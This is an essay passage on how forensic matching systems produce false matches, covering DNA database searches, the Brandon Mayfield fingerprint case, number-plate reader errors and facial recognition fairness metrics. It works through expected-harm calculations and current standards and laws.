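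The disagreement is therefore about which number to report. The California Supreme Court addressed it in *People v. Nelson* (2008), quoting an earlier ruling that "each formula answers a distinctly different question". The court allowed prosecutors to present the random match probability after a database search, because the rarity of a profile is still relevant.

A jury needs to know how likely it is that the defendant left the sample. The database match probability doesn't measure this, and *Good Point, Bad Math* (2013) argues that telling Puckett's jury the chance of coincidence was "one in three" would have misled them. The random match probability isn't enough on its own either. In the example, the likelihood that the defendant left the sample depends heavily on the starting assumptions. It would rise from 62% to 94% if men in the database were ten times as likely as other men to commit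 such a murder.

Someone deciding whether police should run such searches needs the database match probability, because it estimates how often a search of innocent people would match one of them. It is close to what testers of facial recognition call the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Clarke describes a British search with a six-marker profile that matched Raymond Easton, who lived 170 miles from the crime. The random match probability was 1 in 37 million, but the database match probability was 1 in 57. At that rate, about 18 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database would match an innocent person.

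### When more markers solve the problem

Police charged Easton, but he had a solid alibi, and testing more markers cleared him. In Chicago in 2004, a six-marker profile from a burglary matched Diane Myers, who had been in jail at the time. Both false matches came from short profiles, whereas in *People v. Nelson* the laboratory matched 15 markers after searching about 184,000 profiles. Even after multiplying by 184,000, the odds most favourable to the defendant were about one in 5 quintillion (5 followed by 18 zeros), so the choice between formulas made no practical difference.

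Critics doubt these tiny probabilities because of a check of Arizona's database. Among 65,000 profiles, a state employee found 122 pairs of people who shared at least nine of 13 markers, although the quoted chance of such a match was about 1 in 750 million. But 65,000 people form about 2.1 billion pairs, and each pair can agree on nine markers in 715 ways, which gives about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a partial match. *Good Point, Bad Math* adds that the remaining markers showed every pair to be different people. The Arizona result is therefore weak evidence against the reliability of full-profile matches. It is a stronger reason for caution about samples like the one in Puckett's case, which had too few readable markers to show that a match was only partial.

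Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* describes a weekly automated search in California that listed up to 50 potential matches. Checks usually showed that about nine of them were definitive.

Testing more markers doesn't prevent a false match if the DNA reached the evidence by accident. Dolan and Felch (2008), in *The danger of DNA*, report that New Jersey police arrested Jerry Bellamy for the murder of a schoolgirl, Jane Durrua, after a DNA match. Two years later, investigators discovered that the laboratory had contaminated the evidence with Bellamy's DNA while testing his sample for an unrelated case. The profile was his, so even a very small random match probability could not rule out contamination.

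### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it abroad. An FBI examiner marked the places where its ridges ended or split, and a computer searched millions of stored prints for similar arrangements. The search returned 20 candidates. The examiner identified one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source. A second examiner verified the identification and a unit chief agreed.

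All three were wrong. The dates come from the official inquiry, Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006):

| Date in 2004 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | The FBI identifies Mayfield |
| 13 April | Spanish police report that the print is not his |
| 6 May | The FBI arrests Mayfield as a material witness |
| 19 May | A court-appointed expert agrees with the FBI; the same day, Spanish police identify an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud |
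| 20 May | The court releases Mayfield to home detention |
| 24 May | The FBI withdraws its identification |

Daoud's prints were not in the database, so all 20 candidates were innocent. The search had found what examiners call a close non-match, a print from another person that agrees with the crime-scene print far better than a random print would. Ten points in the Madrid print were consistent with both men's fingers. The Office of the Inspector General warned that the size of the database and the power of the search program made close non-matches more likely.

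It also found that the examiners could have avoided the mistake. After seeing ten similar points, they began to use Mayfield's print to interpret unclear parts of the Madrid print, and saw further similarities that were not there. The upper left part of the print didn't fit his finger at all, so they attributed it to a separate touch, despite signs that a single finger had made the whole print. A rule requiring a minimum number of matching points might not have helped, because the examiners believed they had at least 15, more than the 12 that Spain required.

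The second examiner knew that a colleague had already made the identification. The inspectors found no compelling evidence that this had caused the error, partly because the court's expert, who had no reason to defer to the FBI, made the same identification. But the court had appointed that expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the expected answer.

Agents learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing linking him to the Madrid attack. The fingerprint examiners had not known his religion when they identified him, but the inspectors concluded that learning these facts later contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider the identification. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless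 character from American advertisements.

The FBI apologised and changed its procedures. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in its follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), that FBI examiners now had to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at any candidate. In the riskiest cases, such as those that depended on a single print, the second examiner no longer knew the first one's conclusion.

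### How often examiners accept a close non-match

The rate of false fingerprint identifications depends greatly on how the pairs of prints are chosen. Duke Law's *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (2020) gives the results of a proficiency test, studied by Koehler and Liu, in which 125 agencies compared two pairs of close non-matches. False identifications made up 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) on one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the other.

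The agencies were Chinese, so the result could reflect their training. But Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* that two earlier studies had used the first pair. In those studies, 11 of 124 examiners (9%) and 3 of 29 (10%) made the same mistake. The pair is plainly hard for examiners in general, although nobody knows how often police searches produce one like it.

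*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a much larger experiment with a lower average rate of false matches. In it, 156 examiners compared prints like those found at crime scenes with candidates from the FBI's current database. They wrongly identified someone in only 0.2% of comparisons between different people. One examiner made most of these errors, and no two examiners made the same one, so a blind second check would probably have caught them all. The researchers found no evidence that the bigger database had raised the error rate.

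This is good evidence that a careful examiner rarely makes a false identification. An error like the one in the Mayfield case could still happen, because the average error rate over 300 pairs can be low even if almost every examiner would get one particular pair wrong.

The 0.2% is also a share of comparisons between different people, not of identifications. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* confuses the two in describing an earlier experiment. It reports a false positive rate of 0.1%, then states that examiners who declared a match were wrong once in 1,000 times. In the 2025 experiment, four fifths of the pairs came from different people. Only about one in 500 of those pairs produced a false match, but roughly one in 80 identifications was wrong.

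### Number plates: misreadings, old records and the wrong driver

A number-plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, converts the plate into text and looks for the same text on a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. Unlike a comparison of faces, this search requires an exact match. A false alert can come from a misread character or from a list that is wrong or out of date.

On 11 February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a couple after a camera misread a digit on their number plate. Carscoops reports that officers ordered them out at gunpoint and handcuffed both while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The officers took several minutes to realise the mistake, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026).

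Over two years, police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts for vehicles that were supposedly stolen or involved in a felony, and in 71% of them the camera had misread the plate. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over these cameras, cites the figure but doesn't say how many of the alerts led to a stop.

Cameras that misread far fewer than 71% of plates can still produce that result. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, claims that its cameras capture 93% of passing plates accurately. Suppose that a million vehicles pass and the cameras misread the other 7%, or 70,000 plates. If one in 10,000 of the misread numbers is on the hot list, the cameras raise seven false alerts. If only three wanted vehicles pass and each triggers a correct alert, 70% of the alerts are wrong. As with live facial recognition, this share is high mainly because the base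 rate of wanted vehicles is low.

Flock gives a figure of 20 billion plate readings a month, from which the Institute for Justice calculated that over a billion would be wrong. That number overstates the danger, because nearly all of the wrong readings would not match any plate on a list.

Number-plate cameras can read a plate correctly and still lead police to stop an innocent driver, as happened in two cases where the hot list was wrong. In 2018, police stopped Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint while he was driving a rental car to a family Thanksgiving. The car had once been stolen, and nobody had removed it from the list after its owners got it back, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 248*. In Cherry Hills, Colorado, officers repeatedly stopped a driver because police had put his plate on a hot list by mistake.

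In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police forced a mother and the children with her to lie face down on hot pavement at gunpoint after a plate-reader alert. The alert was for a stolen motorcycle with a Montana plate, but she had a family vehicle with a Colorado plate. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes the error as a match to a different vehicle from another state, while the Institute for Justice lists it as a misreading. Either way, police could have seen the mistake by comparing the alert with the vehicle. The city paid $1.9 million to settle the case.

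Even an accurate list identifies only a vehicle, not its driver. Some systems can also search without a plate number. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police used Flock to search for a red Alfa Romeo by make, model and colour. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. They arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

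The Institute for Justice first counted 27 wrongful stops or arrests linked to fixed cameras, and its list has since grown to 36. Machine errors caused about a third of the original 27, and human errors caused the rest. Officers drew their guns in nearly two thirds of the 27 cases. Press reports probably over-represent armed stops, so these shares don't describe all false alerts. Oak Park, Illinois, published more systematic records. In a typical reporting period there, a third or more of the stops prompted by an alert ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

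### The four technologies compared

| | Error per comparison | Size of the search | From match to police action | How someone can contest the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | About 1 in 5 billion in one NIST test | 19 million images in the UK's Police National Database | Moments with live cameras; days or months after a stored-image search | Show identification in the street; later, prove an alibi |
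| DNA | 1 in 1.1 million for Puckett's partial profile; about 1 in a quadrillion for 13 markers | 338,000 profiles in Puckett's case | Often months | Test more markers, if any of the sample is left |
| Fingerprint | About 1 in 500 for examiners on average; 9% to 28% on two hard pairs | More than 67 million people in the FBI's criminal file in 2011 | 48 days for Mayfield | Ask another examiner, who may make the same mistake |
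| Number plate | No published rate; up to 7% of plates misread, on Flock's figures | 20 billion readings a month by Flock's cameras | Minutes | Compare the plate and vehicle with the alert |

These error rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the technologies. The face recognition figure comes from software set to a strict match threshold. The DNA figures cover coincidental matches but not contamination, and the fingerprint figures are error rates for people judging candidate prints that a computer has already selected as similar.

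The table shows that a large database is not dangerous in itself. A coincidental match to a full DNA profile is so unlikely that searching millions of people adds little risk of a false match. Coincidence is harder to rule out with faces and fingerprints, because their features don't have known frequencies that an expert can simply multiply, so nobody can say exactly how rare a close resemblance is. As of 2011, no statistical model for calculating fingerprint probabilities had been validated for casework.

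A driver can usually clear up a misread plate within minutes, but police act so quickly that officers may already have drawn their guns by then. In the Mayfield case, the FBI had seven weeks to check its identification and a warning from Spain, but it used the time to defend its conclusion.

A person's ability to contest a match depends mostly on whether new evidence is available. Tests of extra DNA markers, which the original search had not used, cleared Easton. Puckett's lawyers could not get further tests because the laboratory had used up the sample. Mayfield's lawyers got a new examiner, who looked at the same misleading print and agreed with the FBI.

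## Which measurements show the potential for harm

Published error rates for faces, DNA, fingerprints and number plates measure different things. A measure of potential harm has to combine how often a system matches innocent people, how many searches police run, and what officers do with the results, and no measure in common use combines all three. The table lists the main candidates, with values from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software that searches the UK's Police National Database. The match threshold is 0.80. Values that depend on the mix of searches are for a mix in which half are non-mated, meaning that the person searched for is not in the database.

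| Measure | Formula | Value in the Cognitec test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR by group | A group's non-mated searches that return anyone ÷ all its non-mated searches | 0.0% (white men) to 9.9% (Black women) | How many searches police run |
| Worst-off group's rate | Highest group FPIR | 9.9% | Every other group |
| Gap between groups | Highest group FPIR − lowest | 9.9 points | Whether the rates are high or low |
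| Ratio between groups | Highest group FPIR ÷ lowest | Undefined | Whether the rates are high or low |
| Selectivity | False candidates ÷ non-mated searches | At least 0.027 | What happens to the candidates |
| Precision | Correct returns ÷ all returns | 97% | How many innocent people the software returns |
| Expected false returns | Searches × share non-mated × FPIR | 338 a month | How badly each one ends |
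| Audited outcomes | Wrongful arrests ÷ all arrests after a match | Nobody has published it | Harm that nobody discovers |

### Group rates and their uncertainty

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each group is the best starting point, because it doesn't change with the share of searches that have a true match. But it is only useful when measured at the threshold police use. Cognitec's rate for Black women was 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80 and 1.2% at 0.85, so a force that searched at 0.80 and quoted the result for 0.85 would understate the rate about eightfold.

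A group's rate also needs a margin of error. The National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the 9.9% rate, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15% (a 95% interval). For Asian men, the rate of 5.3% could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. The standard error for white men is 0.0% because none of the 86 white men in the test produced a false positive, but their true rate could still be above zero. If one white man in 29 were prone to false matches, a sample of 86 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

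Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance. The laboratory made six comparisons of false positives (by sex, by ethnicity, by age, and by sex within each ethnic group), each at the 5% significance level. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant about 26% of the time. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Under that stricter threshold, the differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men remain significant, but the overall difference between women and men does not. The laboratory chose not to apply such a correction because it can hide real differences, which is sensible when missing a bias is worse than reporting one that doesn't exist.

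A conclusion about group differences is much less useful without the rates being compared. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a public summary of the Corsight test, reports that group differences at thresholds of 55 and 63 "were not statistically significant", but gives neither the rates nor the number of errors.

The worst-off group's rate is simply the highest FPIR of any group. It is easy to understand, and a regulator can set a ceiling for it. But it depends on how finely the testers divide people:

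| Groups compared | Worst-off group | FPIR at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 3.8% |
| Age | 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Ethnicity | Black people | 5.5% |
| Ethnicity and sex | Black women | 9.9% |

People aged 42 to 76 had a rate of only 0.1%, so young Black women may well have a rate above 9.9%. The test included too few Black women to check this, since dividing the 60 into four age groups would leave about 15 in each. When groups are small, the highest measured rate also tends to be too high. If six groups had the same true rate and each estimate had a standard error of one percentage point, the highest of the six would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Testers should choose the groups before they see the results and recruit enough people in each.

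### Ratios and indices

A ratio seems a natural way to describe unfairness, and NIST publishes several. *FRTE Demographics* covers algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test and divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. For each algorithm, it divides the highest group's false match rate (FMR) separately by the lowest group's rate, the ordinary average of all the groups' rates, and their geometric mean (the 50th root of the product of the 50 rates). The page still lists these measures as drafts.

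NIST also reports the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly errors fall on *n* groups with error rates *x*:

G = (*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)) × (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups) ÷ (2 × *n*² × average *x*)

The factor *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) corrects for small numbers of groups. With it, the result is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group.

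*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) compares two earlier ways of combining false matches and missed matches in one score. It uses the error rates of 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups, copied by hand from a NIST report. In both formulas below, α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight false matches get relative to missed matches.

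- The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses gaps: 1 − (α × largest gap in false match rates + (1 − α) × largest gap in miss rates). A score of 1 is fair.
- The Inequity Rate, from NIST, uses ratios: (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest miss rate)^(1 − α). Again 1 is fair, but there is no upper limit.

The two scores can give opposite impressions of the same algorithm. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the American trade group Security Industry Association, discusses a case in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.01% for white men. If the miss rates were equal and α were 0.5, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate would be 0.99955, which looks almost perfectly fair, but the Inequity Rate would be 3.2, which looks bad.

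The association stresses that even the higher rate is only 0.1%. That is a fair reply for unlocking a phone, but not for a database search. If the database holds 1,000 people from the same group as the person searched for, and the comparisons are independent, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database would return at least one false match 63% of the time, against about 10% for a white man. NIST also warns that a database search magnifies group differences if the affected group is well represented both in the database and among the people searched for.

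Howard and colleagues set three conditions for a good index. Both kinds of error should affect it in an intuitive way at realistic error rates, its scale should have recognisable reference points, and it should still work when a group has no errors. Neither of the earlier scores met all three, so the researchers proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), a weighted sum of the Gini coefficients for false matches (weight α) and misses (weight 1 − α).

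The third condition matters most in practice, because ratios become unreliable when one group's rate is close to zero. At 0.80, Cognitec's software made no false matches for white men, so the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is undefined. Dividing by the geometric mean fails too, since a single zero rate makes the mean zero. Comparing Black women with white women gives the ratio of almost 100 that the press reported, but the 0.1% rate for white women is rounded, so the unrounded ratio could be anywhere between 66 and 198.

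### When fairness improves as everyone gets worse off

GARBE works when some rates are zero, but it shares a more serious fault with the ratios. The next table applies several of these measures to Cognitec's FPIRs for six groups, women and men of each ethnicity.

| Threshold | Lowest FPIR | Highest FPIR | Gap | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ average | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 points | Undefined | 4.5 | 0.90 |
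| 0.80 | 0.0% | 9.9% | 9.9 points | Undefined | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 38.5% | 36.9 points | 24 | 2.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 71.6% | 63.2 points | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 raises every group's false positive rate, yet the ratios and the Gini coefficient all improve. With no threshold, every group's rate is 100%, so all four measures of inequality reach their best possible values at the setting that produces the most false matches.

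GARBE can still favour the setting with more false positives when it includes missed matches. With FPIR in place of the false match rate and equal weights for false positives and missed matches, the index is 0.49 at a threshold of 0.80 and 0.65 at 0.85. A buyer who chose the lower index would get 13 times as many false positives. Howard and colleagues recommend weighing the index against accuracy instead of minimising it alone, which avoids the worst choices as long as the accuracy measure includes false matches.

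The National Physical Laboratory noticed the same pattern in its own results. It warns that applying a threshold makes false positives less frequent for every group but increases the relative imbalance between groups.

Some researchers prefer the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (Alsayed, 2026) recommends as easy to interpret. The paper's data come from an unnamed classifier that was right only 75% of the time, so they are weak evidence about police systems. The gap never becomes undefined, and it rises along with the errors as the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.70, but it falls to zero when there is no threshold.

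The worst-off group's rate doesn't have this weakness, because making the other groups worse off can't improve it. A regulator could set a ceiling on that rate first, and use ratios only to compare systems that meet it. Ratios are still useful for finding causes, since errors that are rare but nearly all fall on one group indicate a problem for the system's developers to fix.

### From rates to numbers of people

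FPIR counts a search once, however many innocent people it returns. NIST records a false positive if a non-mated search yields "any candidates (one or more)" at or above the threshold. Selectivity is the average number of false candidates per non-mated search, so it includes every innocent person returned. If 2% of non-mated searches return one innocent person each, FPIR is 2% and selectivity is 0.02. If those searches return ten each, selectivity rises to 0.2 but FPIR stays at 2%.

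Selectivity is also easier to predict for a larger database. Unlike the formula that scales FPIR, an average doesn't depend on the comparisons being independent. If each comparison has a certain chance of a false match, then

Selectivity = *N* × FMR

even if the false matches come in clusters. In the Cognitec test, selectivity at 0.80 was at least 0.027, since 2.7% of non-mated searches returned at least one picture. The Police National Database has about 106 times as many pictures. If the extra ones were similar to those in the test, and the software scored each in the same way, a non-mated search would return at least 2.8 false candidates on average. This is only an illustration, but it shows why FPIR can't stand alone for a large database. Once most non-mated searches return someone, FPIR can hardly rise further, but the lists keep getting longer.

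Selectivity counts pictures rather than people, so a person with three custody photographs may count three times. A cap on the length of the candidate list also limits how high selectivity can be.

The expected number of false returns per month shows the potential for harm more concretely than the false positive identification rate (FPIR) does. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* gives a figure of 25,000 searches a month. If half are non-mated, an FPIR of 2.7% means that about 338 searches a month return at least one innocent person. If police search for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, the FPIR falls to 0.55% and the total to about 69. A force could replace both estimates with a count if it recorded who it searched for and later checked a sample of the results.

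According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that forces had kept custody images in the database that they should have deleted. Everyone in those images faces a risk of being falsely matched that no accuracy test measures. Police could remove that risk by deleting the images, without changing the software.

### Why equal FPIR and equal precision conflict

An innocent person might want every group to have the same FPIR, while an officer might want a match to be equally trustworthy for every group, which means equal precision. Both demands sound fair, but they usually conflict.

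The conflict follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form. If *b* is the share of a group's searches that have a true match, and each search returns at most one person, then

Odds that a returned match is right = (TPIR ÷ FPIR) × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*))

If two groups have the same true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the same FPIR, the first part is identical for both. The odds can then be equal only if *b* is equal too. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for each of two groups, with a TPIR of 99% and an FPIR of 1% for both:

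| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a true match | 500 | 100 |
| Correct returns | 495 | 99 |
| False returns | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 99% | 92% |

The software treats the two groups identically, but a match is less reliable for Group 2 because fewer of its searches are for people in the database. To raise Group 2's precision to 99% without losing true matches, the developer would have to cut that group's FPIR to 0.11%, a ninth of Group 1's.

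Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published proofs of this kind of conflict in 2016, during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. According to Howard and colleagues, the dispute started with a complaint that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer responded that a given score was about as reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed for the two groups.

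For face searches, the conflict is a good reason to prefer equal FPIR. If police arrest one group more readily, the database holds photographs of more of its members, so more searches for that group have a true match. A rule of equal precision would then permit more false matches for that group because police had already arrested more of its members. In the example, equal precision at 92% would let Group 1's FPIR rise to 9%, nine times Group 2's.

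Precision is still useful to an officer deciding what to do with a particular match, and it should inform how much other evidence police require. But comparing precision between groups isn't enough to establish whether the software is biased.

The conflict also matters less as false matches become rarer. With an FPIR of 0.01%, precision in the example would be 99.99% for Group 1 and 99.91% for Group 2, and with no false matches it would be 100% for both. An algorithm that makes almost no mistakes at the threshold in use can come close to meeting both demands, so the proofs don't justify large differences in FPIR.

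### Building a measure of expected harm

Rates and counts of false matches don't reflect how serious the consequences are. The Federation of American Scientists argues that misusing a result can do more damage than a technical error. A measure of harm should therefore include what police do with a false match:

Harm from false matches = non-mated searches × FPIR × chance of police action × severity of the action

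To get a total, one works this out for each group and each kind of action, then adds the results. The other side of the account is

Harm from missed matches = mated searches × (1 − TPIR) × cost of a miss

Howard and colleagues similarly describe police use in terms of two possible errors, each weighted by its harm to society. They add that a fair system would produce the favourable outcome equally often for every group.

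Here is an invented example in which one missed match counts as one unit of harm.

| What follows a false return | Cases in 1,000 | Harm per case | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator or investigator rejects it | 990 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Police question the person | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Police arrest the person | 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 25.5 |

The average false return therefore causes 0.0255 units of harm, about a fortieth as much as a miss. A single arrest accounts for nearly four fifths of the total harm. Reducing arrests would lower the harm much more than speeding up the operators' checks, even though those checks make up almost all the cases.

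### Choosing between two thresholds

The formula can show what a police force implies when it picks a threshold. At the rates in the Cognitec test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have these effects on 25,000 searches a month, half of them non-mated:

- False returns avoided: 12,500 × (2.7% − 0.2%) ≈ 313
- True returns lost: 12,500 × (99.0% − 97.4%) = 200

The stricter threshold does less harm overall if a false return is at least 200 ÷ 313, or 0.64, times as bad as a miss. This break-even value doesn't depend on the total number of searches, but it does depend on the share with a true match:

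Break-even = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (loss of TPIR ÷ fall in FPIR)

Nobody has published that share for the national database, so the half is a guess. In Scotland, only 2% of searches produced a positive match or lead. The true share was probably higher, because the software and reviewers would have missed some people. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that a "sizeable portion" of police images there were unusable for facial recognition. The next table shows the effect of different assumptions. The "arrest mix" rows assume that police search for each group in proportion to its arrests.

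| Assumption | False returns avoided a month | True returns lost a month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% mated, volunteers' mix | 313 | 200 | 0.64 |
| 10% mated, volunteers' mix | 563 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 2% mated, volunteers' mix | 613 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 50% mated, arrest mix | 64 | 226 | 3.5 |
| 2% mated, arrest mix | 125 | 9 | 0.07 |

The break-even value ranges from about 0.01 to 3.5, even though the software and the two thresholds are the same. In the invented example, the average false return did about 0.026 units of harm. With those weights, the stricter threshold would be better only in the third row, so the police would have a reasonable case for the 0.80 threshold. If one false return in 50, rather than one in 1,000, led to an arrest, the average harm would exceed 0.4, and the stricter threshold would be better in three of the five rows. The right setting therefore depends heavily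 on how many searches have a true match and how often police act on a false one, both of which forces could measure but don't publish.

The calculation also assumes that results from good photographs and a database of about 180,000 images hold for real police pictures and a database of 19 million. It counts every false return as one innocent person, and every lost match as someone an operator would otherwise have recognised. Because the test is small, sampling error in the 2.7% alone means the 0.64 in the first row could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1.

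A total also may not show who benefits. The table below splits the fourth row by the group of the person in the probe. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group.

| Person in the probe | False returns avoided | True returns lost |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 156 |
| Black men | 4 | 39 |
| White women | 2 | 30 |
| Asian men | 44 | 0 |
| Black women | 11 | 2 |
| Asian women | 3 | 0 |
| All | 64 | 226 |

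(Figures in the last column are rounded.) Searches for white people and Black men account for nearly all the lost matches, while searches for Asian men and Black women account for most of the false returns avoided. Raising the threshold only for searches for Asian people and Black women would avoid 58 of the 64 false returns and lose about two true ones. But officers would have to sort suspects by ethnicity and sex before each search, which many people would find objectionable in itself. Each group's rate also comes from only a few dozen volunteers. Buying an algorithm with smaller gaps between groups is a better solution.

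### Are the weights just value judgements?

Someone has to choose how heavily to weight each kind of error, and no experiment can show that a wrongful arrest is, for example, 20 times as bad as a missed match. Critics can reasonably object that putting such a judgement in a formula makes it look like a measurement. Whoever picks the weights could choose them to justify a decision already made.

But a force that sets a threshold has already judged how bad a false return is compared with a miss, even if it never writes that judgement down. Grother says in a lecture that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy". Wilding and Boffey reported that British forces lobbied for the lower threshold. In effect, those forces were giving little weight to false suspects. Under the assumptions of the first row, choosing a threshold of 0.80 over 0.85 means treating a false return as less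 than 0.64 times as bad as a miss. The public can dispute that weighting only if the police disclose the threshold.

A deeper objection is that harms to different people shouldn't be added up. Solving 20 burglaries doesn't compensate an innocent person who has spent months in jail. On this view, some protections should hold regardless of the totals, such as a rule against arresting anyone without independent evidence. Police could still adopt such a rule first and then use the expected-harm formula to choose a threshold for the searches that remain. The rule would also make wrongful arrests less likely, which would reduce the expected harm from each false return.

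The safest way to use the formula is to publish results for a range of weights and show where the decision changes. If the same threshold does best under every weight that people seriously defend, the disagreement about values doesn't affect the choice. When the best threshold depends on which of those weights is used, elected politicians are better placed to decide than a software supplier.

### Audited stops and arrests

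The chance of police action can only be estimated from records of real cases. A useful audit would follow each search from the returned candidates to the operator's decision, any police contact, any arrest, and the evidence that later confirmed the match or cleared the person. The resulting rates would include mistakes by officers as well as by the software. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* said policing was "confident" that training and working practices protect the public from the bias, which an audit could test directly.

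Serious harm is rare per search, so a small audit can easily miss it. If auditors check *n* randomly chosen cases and find no wrongful arrests, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at 95% confidence). Checking 300 cases could therefore rule out a rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases. There are far fewer arrests than searches, so police may be able to review every arrest instead of a sample.

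Audits also take time, because an innocent person may not clear their name for months. Someone who pleads guilty to a crime they didn't commit may never be counted as an error. Police therefore need to measure each group's FPIR at the threshold in use, which can warn them before anyone is harmed, and to audit outcomes by group to check whether the warning was justified.

### What standards and laws require

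The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups. It covers the uncertainty of the estimates and the operational threshold, both of which public claims often omit. A working draft proposed comparing two groups by the ratio of their error rates, and three or more by dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean, a method that fails if any group has no errors. ISO already lists the standard as "to be revised".

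The standard covers how to measure and report a difference, but not how large a difference is acceptable. A supplier could therefore follow it fully and still sell a system with a large difference. This is normal for a testing standard, but it means lawmakers and buyers have to set the limit.

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk. Its main measurement duties are these:

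| Who | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Supplier | State the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions |
| Supplier | Give performance for specific groups "when appropriate" |
| Supplier | Document the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts |
| Supplier | Build in logs of each period of use, the database searched, the probes that led to a match, and who checked the results |
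| Police using retrospective searches | Document each use in the police file and report annually to the authorities |
| European Commission | Publish annual reports on police use of live identification |

The Act also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a retrospective match. It set most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

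These duties would produce much of the data needed to measure harm. The logs could help an auditor estimate precision, because they must include the probes that led to a match. They would be less useful for calculating FPIR, which also requires data on the searches that correctly returned nobody. The Act doesn't mention FPIR, set a maximum rate for any group, or require police to publish the number of people they wrongly stopped. A supplier could emphasise TPIR in its instructions, and buyers would have to ask for the other figures.

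On 4 November 2026, the British government announced plans to require rigorous, independent tests of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race, according to the Home Office. The Home Office's detailed response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), says a new watchdog will monitor compliance and enforce standards. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The government also plans a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses.

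A legal requirement for independent testing would be an improvement, especially if it applied whenever a police force changed its software or threshold. But the announcement doesn't specify a measure, a maximum error rate or a duty to publish results. It also describes the new algorithm for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias". A good reporting rule would require the Home Office to accompany such claims with the threshold, the number of people tested in each group and the margin of error.

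The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wants all police forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on a watchlist. Such testing covers more than a single laboratory test of the algorithm, because two forces can use the same software but expose different people to false matches.

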